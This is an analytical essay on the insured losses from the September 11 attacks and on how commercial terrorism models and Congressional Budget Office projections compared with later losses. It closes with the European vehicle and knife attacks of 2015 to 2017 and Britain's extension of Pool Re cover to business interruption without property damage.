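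The larger omission was the damage and lost business beyond the towers themselves. Their collapse destroyed or severely damaged 50 other buildings and closed all of lower Manhattan. About 1,200 businesses rented space in the complex, and insurers had hardly estimated what these tenants and their neighbours could lose, often because they did not know who the tenants were. Many policies also covered income lost when the authorities closed a street or a supplier's premises burned. Munich Re says that estimating all these possible losses would have cost far more than the expected loss seemed to justify.

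RMS's *Managing Risk in the Aftermath of the World Trade Center Catastrophe* (2002) similarly criticises insurers for looking for concentrations of property across a region, as they had learned to do from hurricanes and earthquakes, but not across a few city blocks. RMS estimated that almost $50 billion of insured commercial property stood within 1,000 metres of a point in lower Manhattan, excluding business interruption. RMS thought the industry had probably underestimated its exposure in and around the World Trade Center by as much as 40%.

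### Losses in many lines at once

Hartwig and Wilkinson give the insured loss by line of business, in 2001 dollars.

| Line | Insured loss ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | 11.0 | 34% |
| Property: World Trade Center | 3.6 | 11% |
| Property: other | 6.0 | 18% |
| Aviation liability | 3.5 | 11% |
| Aircraft | 0.5 | 2% |
| Other liability | 4.0 | 12% |
| Workers' compensation | 1.8 | 6% |
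| Life | 1.0 | 3% |
| Event cancellation | 1.0 | 3% |
| Total | 32.5 | |

(The lines add up to $32.4 billion because of rounding.) The towers account for about a ninth of the total, so even a perfect estimate of the maximum loss for the two buildings would have left out most of what insurers paid.

An insurance company might have covered a bank's offices in one tower, the bank's employees against injury at work, and the airline whose plane hit the building. A different underwriter would have handled each policy, with little reason to ask about the other two. RMS points out that someone pricing workers' compensation might know only an employer's payroll, state and type of business. The policy file might not show that hundreds of the employees worked on the same floors of the same tower.

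Several of these lines had never had a catastrophe, according to Lynch. Claims outside property had made up only about 5% of insured losses in the Northridge earthquake and in the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco. RMS had warned in 1995 that a repeat of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake could kill 3,000 to 8,000 people and cause significant non-property claims. Most insurers still did not try to calculate these claims.

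The losses accumulated at the reinsurers, which take a share of many companies' policies in many lines of insurance. They bore the heaviest losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. The day after the attacks, Munich Re (2001) said it expected claims mainly from aviation, buildings, business interruption, life and workers' compensation insurance.

The September 11 loss was no larger than losses the industry had planned for. RMS's models put the 100-year loss from US natural hazards at $53 billion and the 250-year loss at $69 billion, and insurers generally aimed to survive a loss in that range. The models did not account for terrorism because their event sets contained only natural disasters.

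### The estimates, from September 2001 to the settled loss

*A previously unimaginable risk potential*, a law article, gives a range of $30 billion to $90 billion for the first loss estimates after September 11. The table tracks the main figures, with the early ones in the prices of the time and the last three restating the settled loss in later prices.

| Issued | By | Insured loss ($ billion) | Scope | Price year |
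|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the attacks | PCS | 16.6 | Property | 2001 |
| 2002 | RMS | Up to 52 or more | All lines | 2001–02 |
| June 2002 | PCS | 20.3 | Property | 2001–02 |
| 2002 | Hartwig | 40 | All lines | 2001–02 |
| 2011 | Hartwig and Wilkinson | 32.5 | All lines | 2001 |
| 2011 | Hartwig and Wilkinson | 40.0 | All lines | 2010 |
| 2019 | Congressional Research Service | More than 45 | All lines | 2019 |
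| 2025 | Webel | About 60 | All lines | 2025 |

Published loss figures are easy to confuse because they use dollars of different years. Hartwig's 2002 figure of $40 billion was an estimate that turned out about a quarter too high, while the 2011 figure of $40 billion is the settled loss adjusted for nine years of inflation. RMS's estimate of $52 billion was 60% too high, but it looks slightly low beside Webel's inflation-adjusted $60 billion.

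The property estimates rose, as they had after Andrew and Northridge. PCS raised its figure by 22% after surveying insurers again, Insurance Journal reported, bringing it close to the $20.6 billion that property and business interruption eventually cost. Munich Re's estimate of its own loss also rose at first. On September 12 it expected to lose up to about €1 billion, and eight days later €2.1 billion, although it had not yet received any claims, RTÉ reported. In July 2002 it raised the figure again, to $2.6 billion. Its chief executive then said that more than €600 million of this was for damage that nobody had yet claimed, according to Insurance News 24's *Munich Re May Have Overstated WTC Exposure*.

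The early estimates of total losses across all lines were too high, mainly because they overstated claims outside property. RMS had expected these claims to make up about half of its $52 billion estimate, or $26 billion, but they came to $11.8 billion. That difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of RMS's error. In October 2001 Insurance Journal reported that liability claims alone could reach nearly $15 billion, about twice what aviation and other liability claims cost in the end.

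Part of the explanation is that within two weeks of the attacks, Congress capped the airlines' liability and created a fund that paid $7 billion to victims and their families. RMS had worked out its half-and-half split on September 18, before that law passed, and kept it in its 2002 paper. The settled total also leaves out a 2010 settlement of up to $657.5 million with about 10,000 people whose health had suffered during the rescue and cleanup, but adding it would raise the total by only 2%.

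### One attack or two?

The dispute over what insurers owed for the towers took six years to settle. Silverstein's policies paid up to $3.55 billion for each "occurrence". He argued that the two planes were two separate attacks, which would have entitled him to about $7.1 billion. In October 2001, Swiss Re asked a court to rule that there had been a single loss, arguing that he had insured the complex as one property, according to Insurance Journal (2003).

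A final policy would normally have settled whether the attacks were one occurrence or two, but the insurers had committed themselves before anyone agreed on the wording. Two forms were in circulation. The one written by Silverstein's broker, Willis, defined an occurrence specifically, while the other defined it loosely or not at all. Insurance professionals also disagreed about the number. Silverstein's lawyer said that many Willis brokers, meeting on September 12, thought there had been two occurrences, as Insurance Journal (2003) reported.

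The result depended on which form each insurer had accepted. The court ruled that the Willis form allowed only one payment, and a jury found that Swiss Re and eight other insurers had relied on it. A second jury sided with Silverstein against another group of insurers, a verdict worth about $1.1 billion more to him, according to a press report republished by the law firm Proskauer. He received $4.55 billion in the end, 28% above the limit for one occurrence. The table of losses still lists $3.6 billion for the World Trade Center, which is close to that limit, so the settled total may be about $1 billion too low, unless the rest appears under business interruption. Lynch notes a similar shortfall in Hartwig's 2002 figures.

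This was a test of policy response alone, and it left what Silverstein's insurers owed uncertain by a factor of two.

Insurers might also have refused to pay under the war exclusion that commercial policies had long contained. President Bush called the attacks "acts of war" on September 12. Hartwig judged that the exclusion did not apply, because nobody had declared war and insurers had paid for earlier terrorist attacks.

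### Insurers withdraw

Reinsurers had neither the data nor the models to price terrorism risk, and in the months after the attacks they largely stopped covering it. Insurers could no longer pass the risk on, so they asked state regulators for permission to exclude it. By 2002, 45 states and the District of Columbia had agreed. Knowledge at Wharton, citing congressional testimony by the General Accounting Office, reported that the risk had moved from reinsurers to insurers and then to policyholders.

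Insurers could not exclude terrorism from every policy. Workers' compensation covers injuries at work whatever their cause, and more than half the states required fire policies to follow a standard form that did not allow a terrorism exclusion. To avoid terrorism risk entirely, an insurer had to stop selling both kinds of cover to businesses in likely target areas.

Some terrorism cover was still available after the attacks, at a price. Berkshire sold several large international airlines $1 billion of liability cover for terrorism, and insured the Sears Tower in Chicago for losses above $500 million. Buffett said Berkshire would avoid insuring many towers in one city unless the policies excluded nuclear explosions and the fires that followed them. He was now limiting how much Berkshire could lose on properties close together, which General Re had failed to do before the attacks.

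Owners of stadiums and landmarks had particular trouble finding terrorism cover, which lenders often required. The Congressional Research Service calls the evidence of wider economic harm largely anecdotal. Congress nevertheless created a federal backstop in November 2002 and required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses again.

Insurers now needed to price a risk they had just called unpriceable. In its 2002 paper, RMS had proposed testing portfolios against imagined attacks, such as a truck bomb or a portable nuclear device, while "setting aside the task of estimating probabilities". These tests would show an insurer where it had too much property in one place, but not what premium to charge.

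## Have terrorism losses since 2001 matched what the models projected?

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) created the federal backstop in November 2002 and gave insurers about three months, until February 24, 2003, to offer terrorism cover to every commercial customer. To help insurers set prices, AIR and RMS sold them models that estimated how often attacks would occur. Insured losses since then have been a tiny fraction of the yearly average that such models imply. Whether this counts against the models depends on how much of that average came from attacks on the scale of September 11, which the published estimates don't make clear.

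### Attack rates from experts and from plots

AIR asked a panel of people who had assessed threats for the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Defense and Energy to estimate how often attacks would happen and how attackers would choose among more than 300,000 potential targets. It combined their answers using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and receive anonymous feedback on what the others think. AIR's project manager, Jack Seaquist, said in Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003) that the distribution of attacks mattered more than their frequency. That is true when comparing two buildings, but the total premium depends just as much on frequency.

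RMS treated terrorism as a contest between plotters and police. In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005), written for a submission to Congress, RMS's catastrophe expert Woo argued that large attacks do not follow a Poisson process, because governments clamp down after each one. He saw only an "exceedingly slight chance" of three or more major attacks at separate times in one year. For nuclear terrorism, which had never happened, he proposed splitting the plot into steps, such as obtaining the material and smuggling it, and assigning likelihoods to the possibilities at each step.

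### The dispute over ISO's rates

AIR's parent company, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), calculates average claims costs that insurers use as a starting point for their rates. In early 2003, ISO used AIR's model to sort American cities into three tiers. Hays reported in *ISO Terror Risk Analysis Scored* that New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco were in the riskiest tier, and Boston, Los Angeles, Houston and Seattle were in the second. Everywhere else was in the third.

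New York's insurance superintendent, Gregory Serio, said the proposal would set New York City's rates 150% above those of other cities. Larry Mirel, the commissioner for the District of Columbia, complained in PropertyCasualty360's *Terror Price Battles Begin; D.C. Regulator Questions Data* that ISO rated businesses in the District as twice as likely to be attacked as those just across the border in Maryland and Virginia. He thought this could make insurance in the District two to three times as expensive. He called the data "highly speculative" and pointed out that one of the September 11 planes had hit the Pentagon, which is in Virginia.

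Some of these complaints were more about ISO's tiers than AIR's model. Mirel gave the example of two department stores on opposite sides of a street, one in the District and one in Maryland, that would pay very different prices. Richard Thomas, the chief US underwriter at the insurer AIG, objected that ISO would charge every commercial owner in New York's five boroughs the same. AIR's model held data on individual buildings, so it could have distinguished between them.

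Serio opposed using models at all and wanted rates based on past losses. "We don't allow modeling in New York," he said. But a rate based only on the bombings of the 1990s would have made terrorism cover nearly free again, and a rate that included September 11 would have depended almost entirely on that one event. The regulators also had reason to want low prices whatever the true risk, since Mirel worried openly that high prices would drive businesses out of the District.

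ISO's spokesman conceded that it had little historical data. On February 11, thirteen days before the deadline, ISO was still talking to regulators and had not filed rates in any of the top-tier jurisdictions. AIG had rejected the method, but ACE, another large insurer, was willing to use the rates in some cases.

A decade later, RMS put 41% of the country's expected yearly terrorism loss in New York, 15% in Chicago, 8% in Los Angeles, 7% in San Francisco and 5% in Washington. ISO had ranked Washington above Los Angeles. The two rankings don't strictly conflict, because a city's share of losses also depends on how much property and how many people it has, but Washington's place in the top tier did not mean it had a large share of expected losses.

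### The Congressional Budget Office's estimates

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, has published the clearest projections. It consults insurers' actuaries and reviews the models they use to set premiums, so its figures summarize the industry's view and are not an independent check on it. In *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014), CBO put the expected insured loss covered by TRIA at $2.1 billion a year, including about $650 million from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks (called unconventional attacks below). It expected losses to be far below $2.1 billion in most years.

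The table lists that figure with CBO's other estimates and one comparison by RMS. The 2007 estimate of yearly losses appears in a U.S. House of Representatives report, and Insurance Journal reported the 2006 figure. The others come from CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*; the working paper *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond*; and Beider and Torregrosa's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (2020).

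| Issued | Projection | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | $1.5 billion of government costs over ten years | Two-year extension of TRIA |
| September 2007 | $2.6 billion of insured losses a year, in 2007 dollars | A bill requiring insurers to offer cover for unconventional attacks |
| 2007 | $7.7 billion of federal spending | The seven-year extension that Congress enacted, without that requirement |
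| Late 2013 | Losses comparable with severe winter storms and tornadoes at 100 to 500 years, and with hurricanes and earthquakes at longer return periods | RMS's model, before policy terms |
| June 2014 | $2.1 billion of insured losses a year, in 2014 dollars, and $4.0 billion of federal spending | Proposed seven-year extension |
| Early 2015 | $2.1 billion of insured losses in 2015, rising with the economy | A possible extension, after TRIA had lapsed |
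| 2015 | $3.1 billion of federal spending over ten years | The extension passed in January 2015 |
| 2020 | Net savings for the government on average | The extension to 2027 |

CBO expects the government to save money because, after most attacks, it would recover more from a surcharge on policyholders than it had paid out. In March 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) recommended extending the programme to 2034, CBO had not yet supplied an estimate.

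CBO said in early 2015 that its estimates of expected losses had fallen since 2007, as had those of some commercial modellers. CBO's figure dropped from $2.6 billion to $2.1 billion, but the 2007 figure included about $1 billion for a proposed requirement to cover unconventional attacks and up to $100 million for adding group life insurance. Without these, the 2007 estimate would have been about $1.5 billion, which suggests that expected losses had risen.

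CBO's estimates of federal spending show the opposite trend. Its estimate for a seven-year extension fell from $7.7 billion in 2007 to $4.0 billion in 2014, although the government's share of losses was to shrink only slightly, from 85% to 80%. This is probably the better comparison, because it doesn't require subtracting rounded estimates for provisions that Congress later dropped. But the two comparisons are hard to reconcile, and "the CBO estimate" is not a steady benchmark, because its trend depends on which figures are used.

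RMS also published estimated losses of $530 billion for a five-kiloton nuclear bomb in Chicago, $216 billion for 75 kilograms of anthrax slurry in Philadelphia, and $17 billion for a tonne of sarin in New York. Insurers would not pay all of this, because most property policies exclude unconventional attacks. Workers' compensation cannot exclude them, and it accounts for $207 billion of the Chicago figure.

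The US Treasury also collects scenario losses, by describing an attack and asking insurers what they would owe. According to its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers reported about $1.5 billion for an attack in Newark, New Jersey, and $14.6 billion for a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Nearly nine-tenths of the Ashburn figure came from the cyber part. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so an actual attack cannot show whether such figures are too high or too low on average.

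### What insurers lost

PCS, which Verisk owns, has compiled a worldwide list of terrorist attacks that cost insurers at least $25 million in property damage and business interruption. These are the entries after September 11 in Verisk's *PCS Terror Methodology*, which runs to 2016.

| Year | Events | Insured loss ($ million) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 | 64 | Probably London |
| 2006 | 1 | 80 | Probably Madrid |
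| 2008 | 1 | 103 | Mumbai |
| 2013 | 1 | 65 | Not named |
| 2016 | 2 | 457 | Brussels airport and south-eastern Turkey |
| Total | 6 | 769 | |

The worldwide total for 15 years is therefore little more than a third of what CBO expected the United States alone to lose in one average year. PCS leaves out workers' compensation and liability claims, as well as attacks with losses below $25 million, but the omitted losses would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

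The 2016 figure includes a Turkish loss of 500 million lira, roughly $165 million at that year's exchange rate. Subtracting it leaves about $290 million for Brussels. If the 2005 and 2006 entries were for London and Madrid, Western Europe's listed losses come to around $435 million, or $29 million a year. The list has no entry for 2004 or 2015, although the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the Paris attacks of November 2015 together killed more than 300 people.

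The best-known attack in the United States during this period was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. The $65 million event on Verisk's list for that year was probably a different attack, because Verisk does not name Boston among the cities on the list. If it was the bombing, it would be the only American entry in 15 years. TRIA covers an attack only if the Treasury certifies it and insured losses exceed $5 million. CBO wrote 14 months after the bombing that no covered event had yet occurred.

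Woo anticipated part of this pattern in 2005, when he expected attackers to avoid guarded buildings and turn to targets such as public transport, which would move the risk from commercial insurers to the public sector. The forecast has held up well, although attackers had already bombed trains in Madrid in 2004. This shift is also a reason to doubt an average loss calculated mainly from attacks on expensive property.

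Insurers kept charging for the larger risk. The Treasury estimates that they earned as much as $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or about $2.8 billion a year. This excludes $13.1 billion earned by captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they cover. CBO's 2014 figures imply that insurers' share of the expected loss, after federal payments, was about $1.5 billion a year. Premiums also had to cover operating expenses and the cost of holding capital against a very bad year, so charging nearly twice the expected loss does not prove that insurers overcharged.

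### What the quiet years rule out

A run of years without losses can be consistent with an average of $2.1 billion a year. CBO says the September 11 attacks would have cost about $35 billion in lines that TRIA covers. One attack of that size every 17 years would by itself produce that average. If such attacks occurred at random at that rate, there would be a 49% chance of none in the 12 years from 2003 to 2014.

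The starting year matters as much here as it did for the hurricane forecasts. Starting in 2001 instead of 2003 gives average losses of $2.5 billion a year to 2014, above CBO's figure. But it would be unfair to count September 11 as a success for the models, because modellers built them in response to it.

But CBO assumed, on the basis of industry models, that attacks on the scale of September 11 would happen "very rarely, if at all", so most of its average came from other attacks. If "very rarely" means once a century, attacks on that scale contribute $350 million a year. Unconventional attacks contribute another $650 million, which leaves about $1.1 billion to come from other conventional attacks. If these cost $5 billion each, there should be one every four or five years, and the chance of seeing none in 12 years is about 7%. At $2 billion each, the chance is about one in 700.

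The quiet years are therefore evidence against some versions of the $2.1 billion estimate, especially any that assumed frequent, moderate-sized bombings. They provide almost no evidence about the part that came from nuclear or biological attacks. CBO's cost estimate gives only the average, without the attack rates behind it, so it doesn't show which version the office had in mind.

### Did the revisions follow evidence?

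In its 2007 estimate, CBO said it was unclear whether terrorists had planned attacks that the police prevented or had not tried at all. It described the models as relying on expert opinion rather than historical data. Modellers knew more by 2014, when CBO reported that expected losses had fallen. CBO said then that law enforcement had stopped several attempts and that modellers were also using information about failed plots.

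That improved the evidence and could have justified lower rates. But terrorism premiums had also fallen steadily, partly because perceptions of the risk had changed and partly because insurance of all kinds had become more plentiful. CBO doesn't separate the effect of the plot data from that of a decade without a large attack. Lowering an estimate a little after such a decade would be reasonable, but halving the expected federal cost would need other support, such as evidence that police were catching a larger share of plots.

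AIR then moved in the opposite direction, raising the frequency of attacks in its updated US model (Chia, 2016). Chia, a consultant at the firm, supported the increase with a chart of attacks in the United States from 2002 to 2014 that used weapons similar to those in the model, and with a longer account of the rise of the Islamic State. The increase cannot have been a response to insurers' losses, since Chia noted the lack of recent large attacks.

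The evidence still did not fit neatly. Her examples of recent attacks included the shootings in Orlando and San Bernardino and at the magazine Charlie Hebdo, but AIR had left shootings out of the model because they do little damage to property. The chart ended in 2014, before most of the attacks she described. The attacks presumably influenced the new rate through AIR's expert panel, which still used the Delphi method. A rise in the number of small attacks may mean that large ones are more likely too, or that attackers have given up on large ones, and the model's users had to rely on the panel to judge which was true.

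### RMS's near misses

Because there were few losses to compare with its model, RMS also took near misses into account. In its 2013 paper, it said that the resulting frequency of attacks in the decade after September 11 "aligns closely" with the frequency in its model. Plots are more common than successful attacks, so counting them should reveal more about the underlying rate.

RMS started with its count of plots, which included 30 major ones that ended in convictions in that decade. It then allowed for the chance of police interception, which in its model rises with the number of plotters, and for the chance that the weapon would not work. The calculation amounts to this:

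Expected attacks = sum over all plots of (chance that police miss the plot) × (chance that the weapon works)

If there are 30 plots in a decade, each with a 10% chance of escaping the police and a 50% chance that the weapon works, the expected number of attacks is 1.5. If the chances are 20% and 70%, it is 4.2. These percentages are only illustrative, but the three American plots that RMS lists as having escaped the police cannot narrow the range much.

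The three plots out of 30 that escaped interception were Richard Reid's shoe bomb in 2001, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's underwear bomb in 2009 and Faisal Shahzad's car bomb in Times Square in 2010. All three devices failed. Three escapes out of 30 would be unsurprising whether the true escape rate was 5% or 20%.

RMS chose the plots, the probabilities and the standard for a close match, and it also sells the model. The link between the number of plotters and the chance of interception is part of that model, so the check is partly circular. RMS had also updated the model continually since 2002, so by 2013 the model's attack rate may already have reflected the plots RMS was comparing it with. If so, the match shows only that the model fits past plots, not that it predicted them.

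Convictions are also an imperfect count of plots. They include some stings in which undercover agents supplied a fake bomb to plotters who might never have obtained a real one, and they omit plots that police never discovered or that ended without a trial. The conventional bombs in RMS's model start at 600 pounds, while RMS described many of the real plotters as amateurs "with more enthusiasm than skill", so even an accurate count of such plots would be little help in estimating how often someone will destroy a skyscraper.

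RMS did not say what result would have counted against the model. In 2002 it could have published the attack rate, rules for counting plots, and a range outside which it would accept that the rate was wrong. The plot count is still useful for rejecting extreme views. It shows that people kept trying to attack the United States, so the lack of losses was not due to a lack of attempts. It also shows that the police stopped most of the plots they knew about.

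### Attackers who respond to defences

Thomas of AIG had raised a different objection in 2003. He called AIR's approach a static analysis of a dynamic threat, because terrorists who think a target will be difficult to hit "will move on". Updating the rates would not be enough to fix this, because an analyst's probability for a building averages over things the analyst doesn't know, such as which entrance is unguarded, and an attacker can find these out and choose accordingly. If owners use the analyst's ratings to decide which buildings to protect, the ratings also change where the next attack is likely.

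Woo accepted that attackers switch targets and gave an example from Istanbul. After the bombings of two American embassies in Africa in 1998, the United States spent several hundred million dollars protecting its other embassies. In 2003 terrorists surveyed the American embassy in Istanbul, which had moved to a well-defended site, but bombed the British consulate and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC instead. American spending had made a British building more likely to be attacked, and a model based on past attacks on British consulates would not have reflected the added risk.

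His solution was game theory, the mathematics of how opponents choose in response to one another. He pointed to surveillance files found in 2004, in which al-Qaeda had recorded the security and structural weaknesses of financial buildings in New York and Washington. He argued that analysts ranked targets in much the same way. That supports the targets chosen for the model, but the files also recorded how security varied by place and time, which an insurer's model is unlikely to include.

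RMS's broader reply is that switching changes where attacks happen, while police and intelligence services limit how many succeed. It called the yearly frequency "quite narrowly bounded". This is a fair defence of a national total, but it is less useful to an insurer whose properties are all in one city, because that insurer needs to know where attacks will happen.

The claim that a successful attack prevents others from following is also weaker than RMS suggested. RMS's own list of British plots that escaped the police includes the London transport bombings of July 7, 2005 and a second attempt on July 21. The police did not stop the second attempt even though they were presumably as alert as they had ever been, and it caused little damage only because the bombs failed.

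Limiting the number of attacks does not limit their average cost, either. One successful attack every five years could cost an average of a few million dollars a year or several billion, depending on its size. RMS relies on large plots being easier to detect, and cites Osama bin Laden's instruction that plots against the United States should involve no more than ten people. September 11 involved 19 hijackers. Security has improved since then, so a plot of that size would probably have less chance of succeeding today. But RMS describes terrorism cover as insurance against the failure of counterterrorism, and there has been no failure on that scale since 2001 from which to estimate how often one will occur.

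## Did the models include the vehicle, gun and knife attacks of 2015 to 2017?

The two terrorism models that insurers use most, from RMS and AIR, left out shootings, stabbings and vehicle attacks on crowds. A smaller rival, Sunstone, included all three. The omission made little difference to estimates of whether an insurer could survive a bad year, because such attacks do little damage to buildings. It mattered more for pricing cover against lost income, and it made the models poor at predicting how many people terrorists would kill.

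The table lists the main attacks in Western Europe from 2015 to 2017, with death tolls that exclude the attackers. Terrorists killed 36 people in Great Britain in 2017, according to the *Terrorism Frequency Report* (2019) by Pool Re, the government-backed company that reinsures terrorism risk in Britain. Of those 36 people, 35 died in the three British attacks in the table.

| Attack | Method | Deaths | Known losses | Method in the RMS or AIR model? |
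|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, November 2015 | Guns and suicide vests | 130 | Insured loss probably under $25 million | No |
| Brussels, March 2016 | Suicide bombs | 32 | Disputed (see below) | Only far larger bombs |
| Nice, July 2016 | Truck | 86 | €300 million to the economy, no known property claims | No |
| Berlin, December 2016 | Truck | 13 | Insured loss probably under $25 million | No |
| Westminster, March 2017 | Car and knife | 5 | – | No |
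| Manchester Arena, May 2017 | Suicide bomb | 22 | – | Only far larger bombs |
| London Bridge, June 2017 | Van and knives | 8 | At least £1.4 million, mostly uninsured | No |
| Barcelona and Cambrils, August 2017 | Van, car and knives | 16 | – | No |

The $25 million limits for Paris and Berlin are based on their absence from the PCS list, whose figures imply a loss of about $290 million for Brussels. Pool Re puts the total loss from the Brussels airport bombing at about €200 million, including only €3 million for property damage and €42 million for business interruption. PCS counts only those two kinds of loss, yet its figure is more than five times Pool Re's total for them, and the two are hard to reconcile. If Pool Re is right, even a bombing in a major airport caused 14 times as much loss from business interruption as from property damage.

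### What the three models could simulate

Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, compared the three main commercial models using the vendors' technical documents. They list AIR's model as Touchstone, the name of the software it runs on. Their comparison of conventional attacks follows, with bomb sizes given as the equivalent weight of TNT.

| Attack type | Sunstone | RMS | Touchstone (AIR) |
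|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Under 25 kg to 10,000 kg | 272 kg to 10,000 kg | 226 kg to 23,000 kg |
| Fire | Arson of any kind | 34,000-litre petrol tanker | None |
| Shooting | Lone gunman to team assault | None | None |
| Vehicle as a weapon | Aircraft, truck or ship | Large aircraft | Large or small aircraft |
| Hijacking or hostage-taking | One general type | Industrial explosions only | None |

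The smallest bombs in the RMS and AIR models were much too heavy for a person to carry, so neither event set included attacks like the Brussels and Manchester bombings. None of the eight attacks in the first table resembled an event that either model could simulate.

Most of the attacks also happened outside the areas for which the models calculated probabilities. AIR calculated attack probabilities only for the United States. RMS did so for seven countries, including Great Britain but not France, Belgium, Germany or Spain, and London was the only British city on its list of target locations. Of the eight attacks, only Westminster and London Bridge happened in a place where RMS could have assigned a probability, and its list of weapons excluded both. Pool Re found that almost 40% of Islamist attacks in Europe since mid-2014 were in urban areas with fewer than a million people, which a list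 of major cities would tend to miss.

Sunstone covered 241 countries and about 1.3 million targets. Mitchell and Silke relied on a Sunstone document from 2014, so at least one modeller had apparently thought of truck attacks and shootings before the attacks in Paris and Nice. Although Mitchell worked for Guy Carpenter, the broker that owns Sunstone, Mitchell and Silke call Sunstone's approach to probabilities "somewhat arbitrary" and criticise its damage calculations for ignoring how buildings are constructed.

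A model can include an attack type and still give it an unrealistic rate. Sunstone's modellers count past attacks by region, weapon and target, weighting an attack from the last five years at 0.65 and one more than 25 years old at 0.02. Experts can then raise or lower each frequency by up to 20%. A combination of weapon and target with no past attacks in a region would start at zero, and a percentage adjustment would leave it there. Mitchell and Silke don't report the rate that Sunstone gave truck attacks in France before Nice. The modellers deserve credit for including this type of attack, but nobody has shown that the model forecast the attacks.

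The RMS document dates from 2012, and RMS was still releasing new versions of the model in 2020, so the comparison has to allow for the document's age. Writing in December 2023, about two decades after the first terrorism models went on sale, Mitchell and Silke planned to run all three models on the same set of insured properties, and only later to compare the results with realized losses. They suspected that insurers found the models' results "good enough" because few people in the market understood terrorism well and there had been so few large losses since September 11.

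### The modellers' defence

The vendors had noticed a shift toward simpler attacks before 2015. AIR's experts noted in 2011, according to Claims Journal, that terrorists were relying more on less destructive weapons that took less skill to use. RMS's *Managing the changing landscape of terrorism risk* (2014) announced lower frequencies of large attacks for the United Kingdom and four other countries, but warned that the risk from lone attackers "remains high". RMS said it had concentrated on attacks large enough to threaten an insurer's solvency. AIR had left out shootings because of the lack of property damage.

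RMS also had some of the data it would have needed to model smaller attacks. RMS (2017) counted 92 plots against the West linked to Syria and Iraq from 2013 to 2016, which led to 38 attacks and 9 failed attacks. About half of the plots got as far as an attempt, compared with 3 of the 30 major American plots RMS counted in the decade after September 11. The two lists cover different countries and kinds of plot, but group size may also help explain the gap. In RMS's modelling, police were almost three times as likely to stop a group of seven to ten as a single attacker.

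The defence is sound for solvency purposes. Even the higher estimate for Brussels is small beside the billions that a truck bomb in a financial district could cost. Adding the other attacks to the event set would have made the model larger and harder to maintain, with almost no effect on an insurer's 200-year loss.

The models failed as forecasts of harm to people. The eight attacks killed 312 people, and the RMS and AIR models could not have simulated any of them. The vendors did not sell the models for this purpose, but their announcements were easy to misread. Someone who learned in September 2014 that RMS had lowered its attack frequencies for Britain might have concluded that terrorism there was becoming less dangerous, when RMS had lowered only the frequency of attacks that could ruin an insurer.

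Pricing is a harder test because it depends on what the policy covers. A shooting in an office may barely damage the building but still lead to many workers' compensation claims. AIR sold its model for workers' compensation as well as property, so a lack of property damage did not justify leaving shootings out. Even Chia, writing for AIR, noted that the attacks in Nice, Orlando, San Bernardino and Paris had turned attention to workers' compensation, life and health insurance, and business interruption.

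### Borough Market and losses without damage

On June 3, 2017, three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people around Borough Market. Police closed off the area for ten days, so the market's 153 stallholders could not reach their stalls. Pool Re puts the losses at £1.4 million or more, which is about £9,000 a stall.

Few of the businesses are thought to have had terrorism insurance, and it would probably not have helped them. Policies backed by Pool Re paid for lost income only if the attack had also damaged commercial property, and this one did very little damage. The requirement came from the law that set up the government's guarantee in 1993, after the IRA's bombs in the City of London. That law limited the guarantee to losses caused by damage to commercial property, according to the UK government's *Extension of Terrorism Reinsurance Fact Sheet* (2018).

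Pool Re counted 65 Islamist attacks in Western Europe from mid-2014 and found that two-thirds would not have triggered a property policy. After the Manchester bombing, 19 businesses were inside the inner police cordon, and others lost customers for months because the arena stayed closed. Some owners thought their insurance would pay, but their insurers told them it wouldn't. Tourism revenue in the Paris region fell by 6.1% in the year after the November 2015 attacks.

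Pool Re had identified the gap after the attacks of 2015 and 2016, before the London Bridge attack, according to Captive International's *UK extends Pool Re terrorism cover to include non-damage business interruption*. Parliament closed it with the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019, which allowed Pool Re to reinsure lost income even where nothing had been damaged. Insurers can now pass on losses to Pool Re when customers or owners cannot reach the premises, or when customers stay away after an attack nearby. The change does not cover cyber attacks. It also did not apply to earlier losses, and the government refused to compensate the businesses that the old rule had left out.

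Insurers paid little for these small attacks partly because policies did not cover most of the losses, which weakens the claim that such attacks cost insurers little. If the London Bridge attack happened today, it could cause insured losses that it did not cause in 2017, but only if the traders had bought cover. Pool Re quotes an estimate that about 10% of small businesses buy it.

Small attacks can also affect the average annual loss more than they affect extreme losses. If ten attacks a year each cost insured businesses £1.4 million, they would add £14 million to the average annual loss, as much as a £1 billion truck bomb once every 71 years. An insurer whose model left out small attacks would charge too little for this cover, even if its estimate of the 200-year loss was about right.

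Pool Re's members wanted to pass on the new risk of losing income without property damage because they found it difficult to understand and model, according to slides from a Pool Re presentation (2019). The loss depends on how long police keep a street closed and how long shoppers stay frightened, neither of which an engineer can calculate from the size of a bomb. Even for the bombs it did simulate, AIR estimated lost income from the damage to each building, according to Mitchell and Silke, so an undamaged shop behind a police cordon would presumably have shown no loss. Sunstone assigned truck attacks no property damage but did estimate the business interruption they caused, which is closer to what happened at Borough Market.

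### New Orleans, Bondi Beach and the current models

Attackers have continued to use these methods. On January 1, 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. (Insurance Journal's count of 15 appears to include the attacker.) Insurance Journal reported that an analyst at the rating agency AM Best expected losses from closed businesses and from claims that venues had provided too little security. As of September 2025, the US Treasury had not certified any attack under the federal backstop, according to M. Sartain's written testimony to a House subcommittee (2025).

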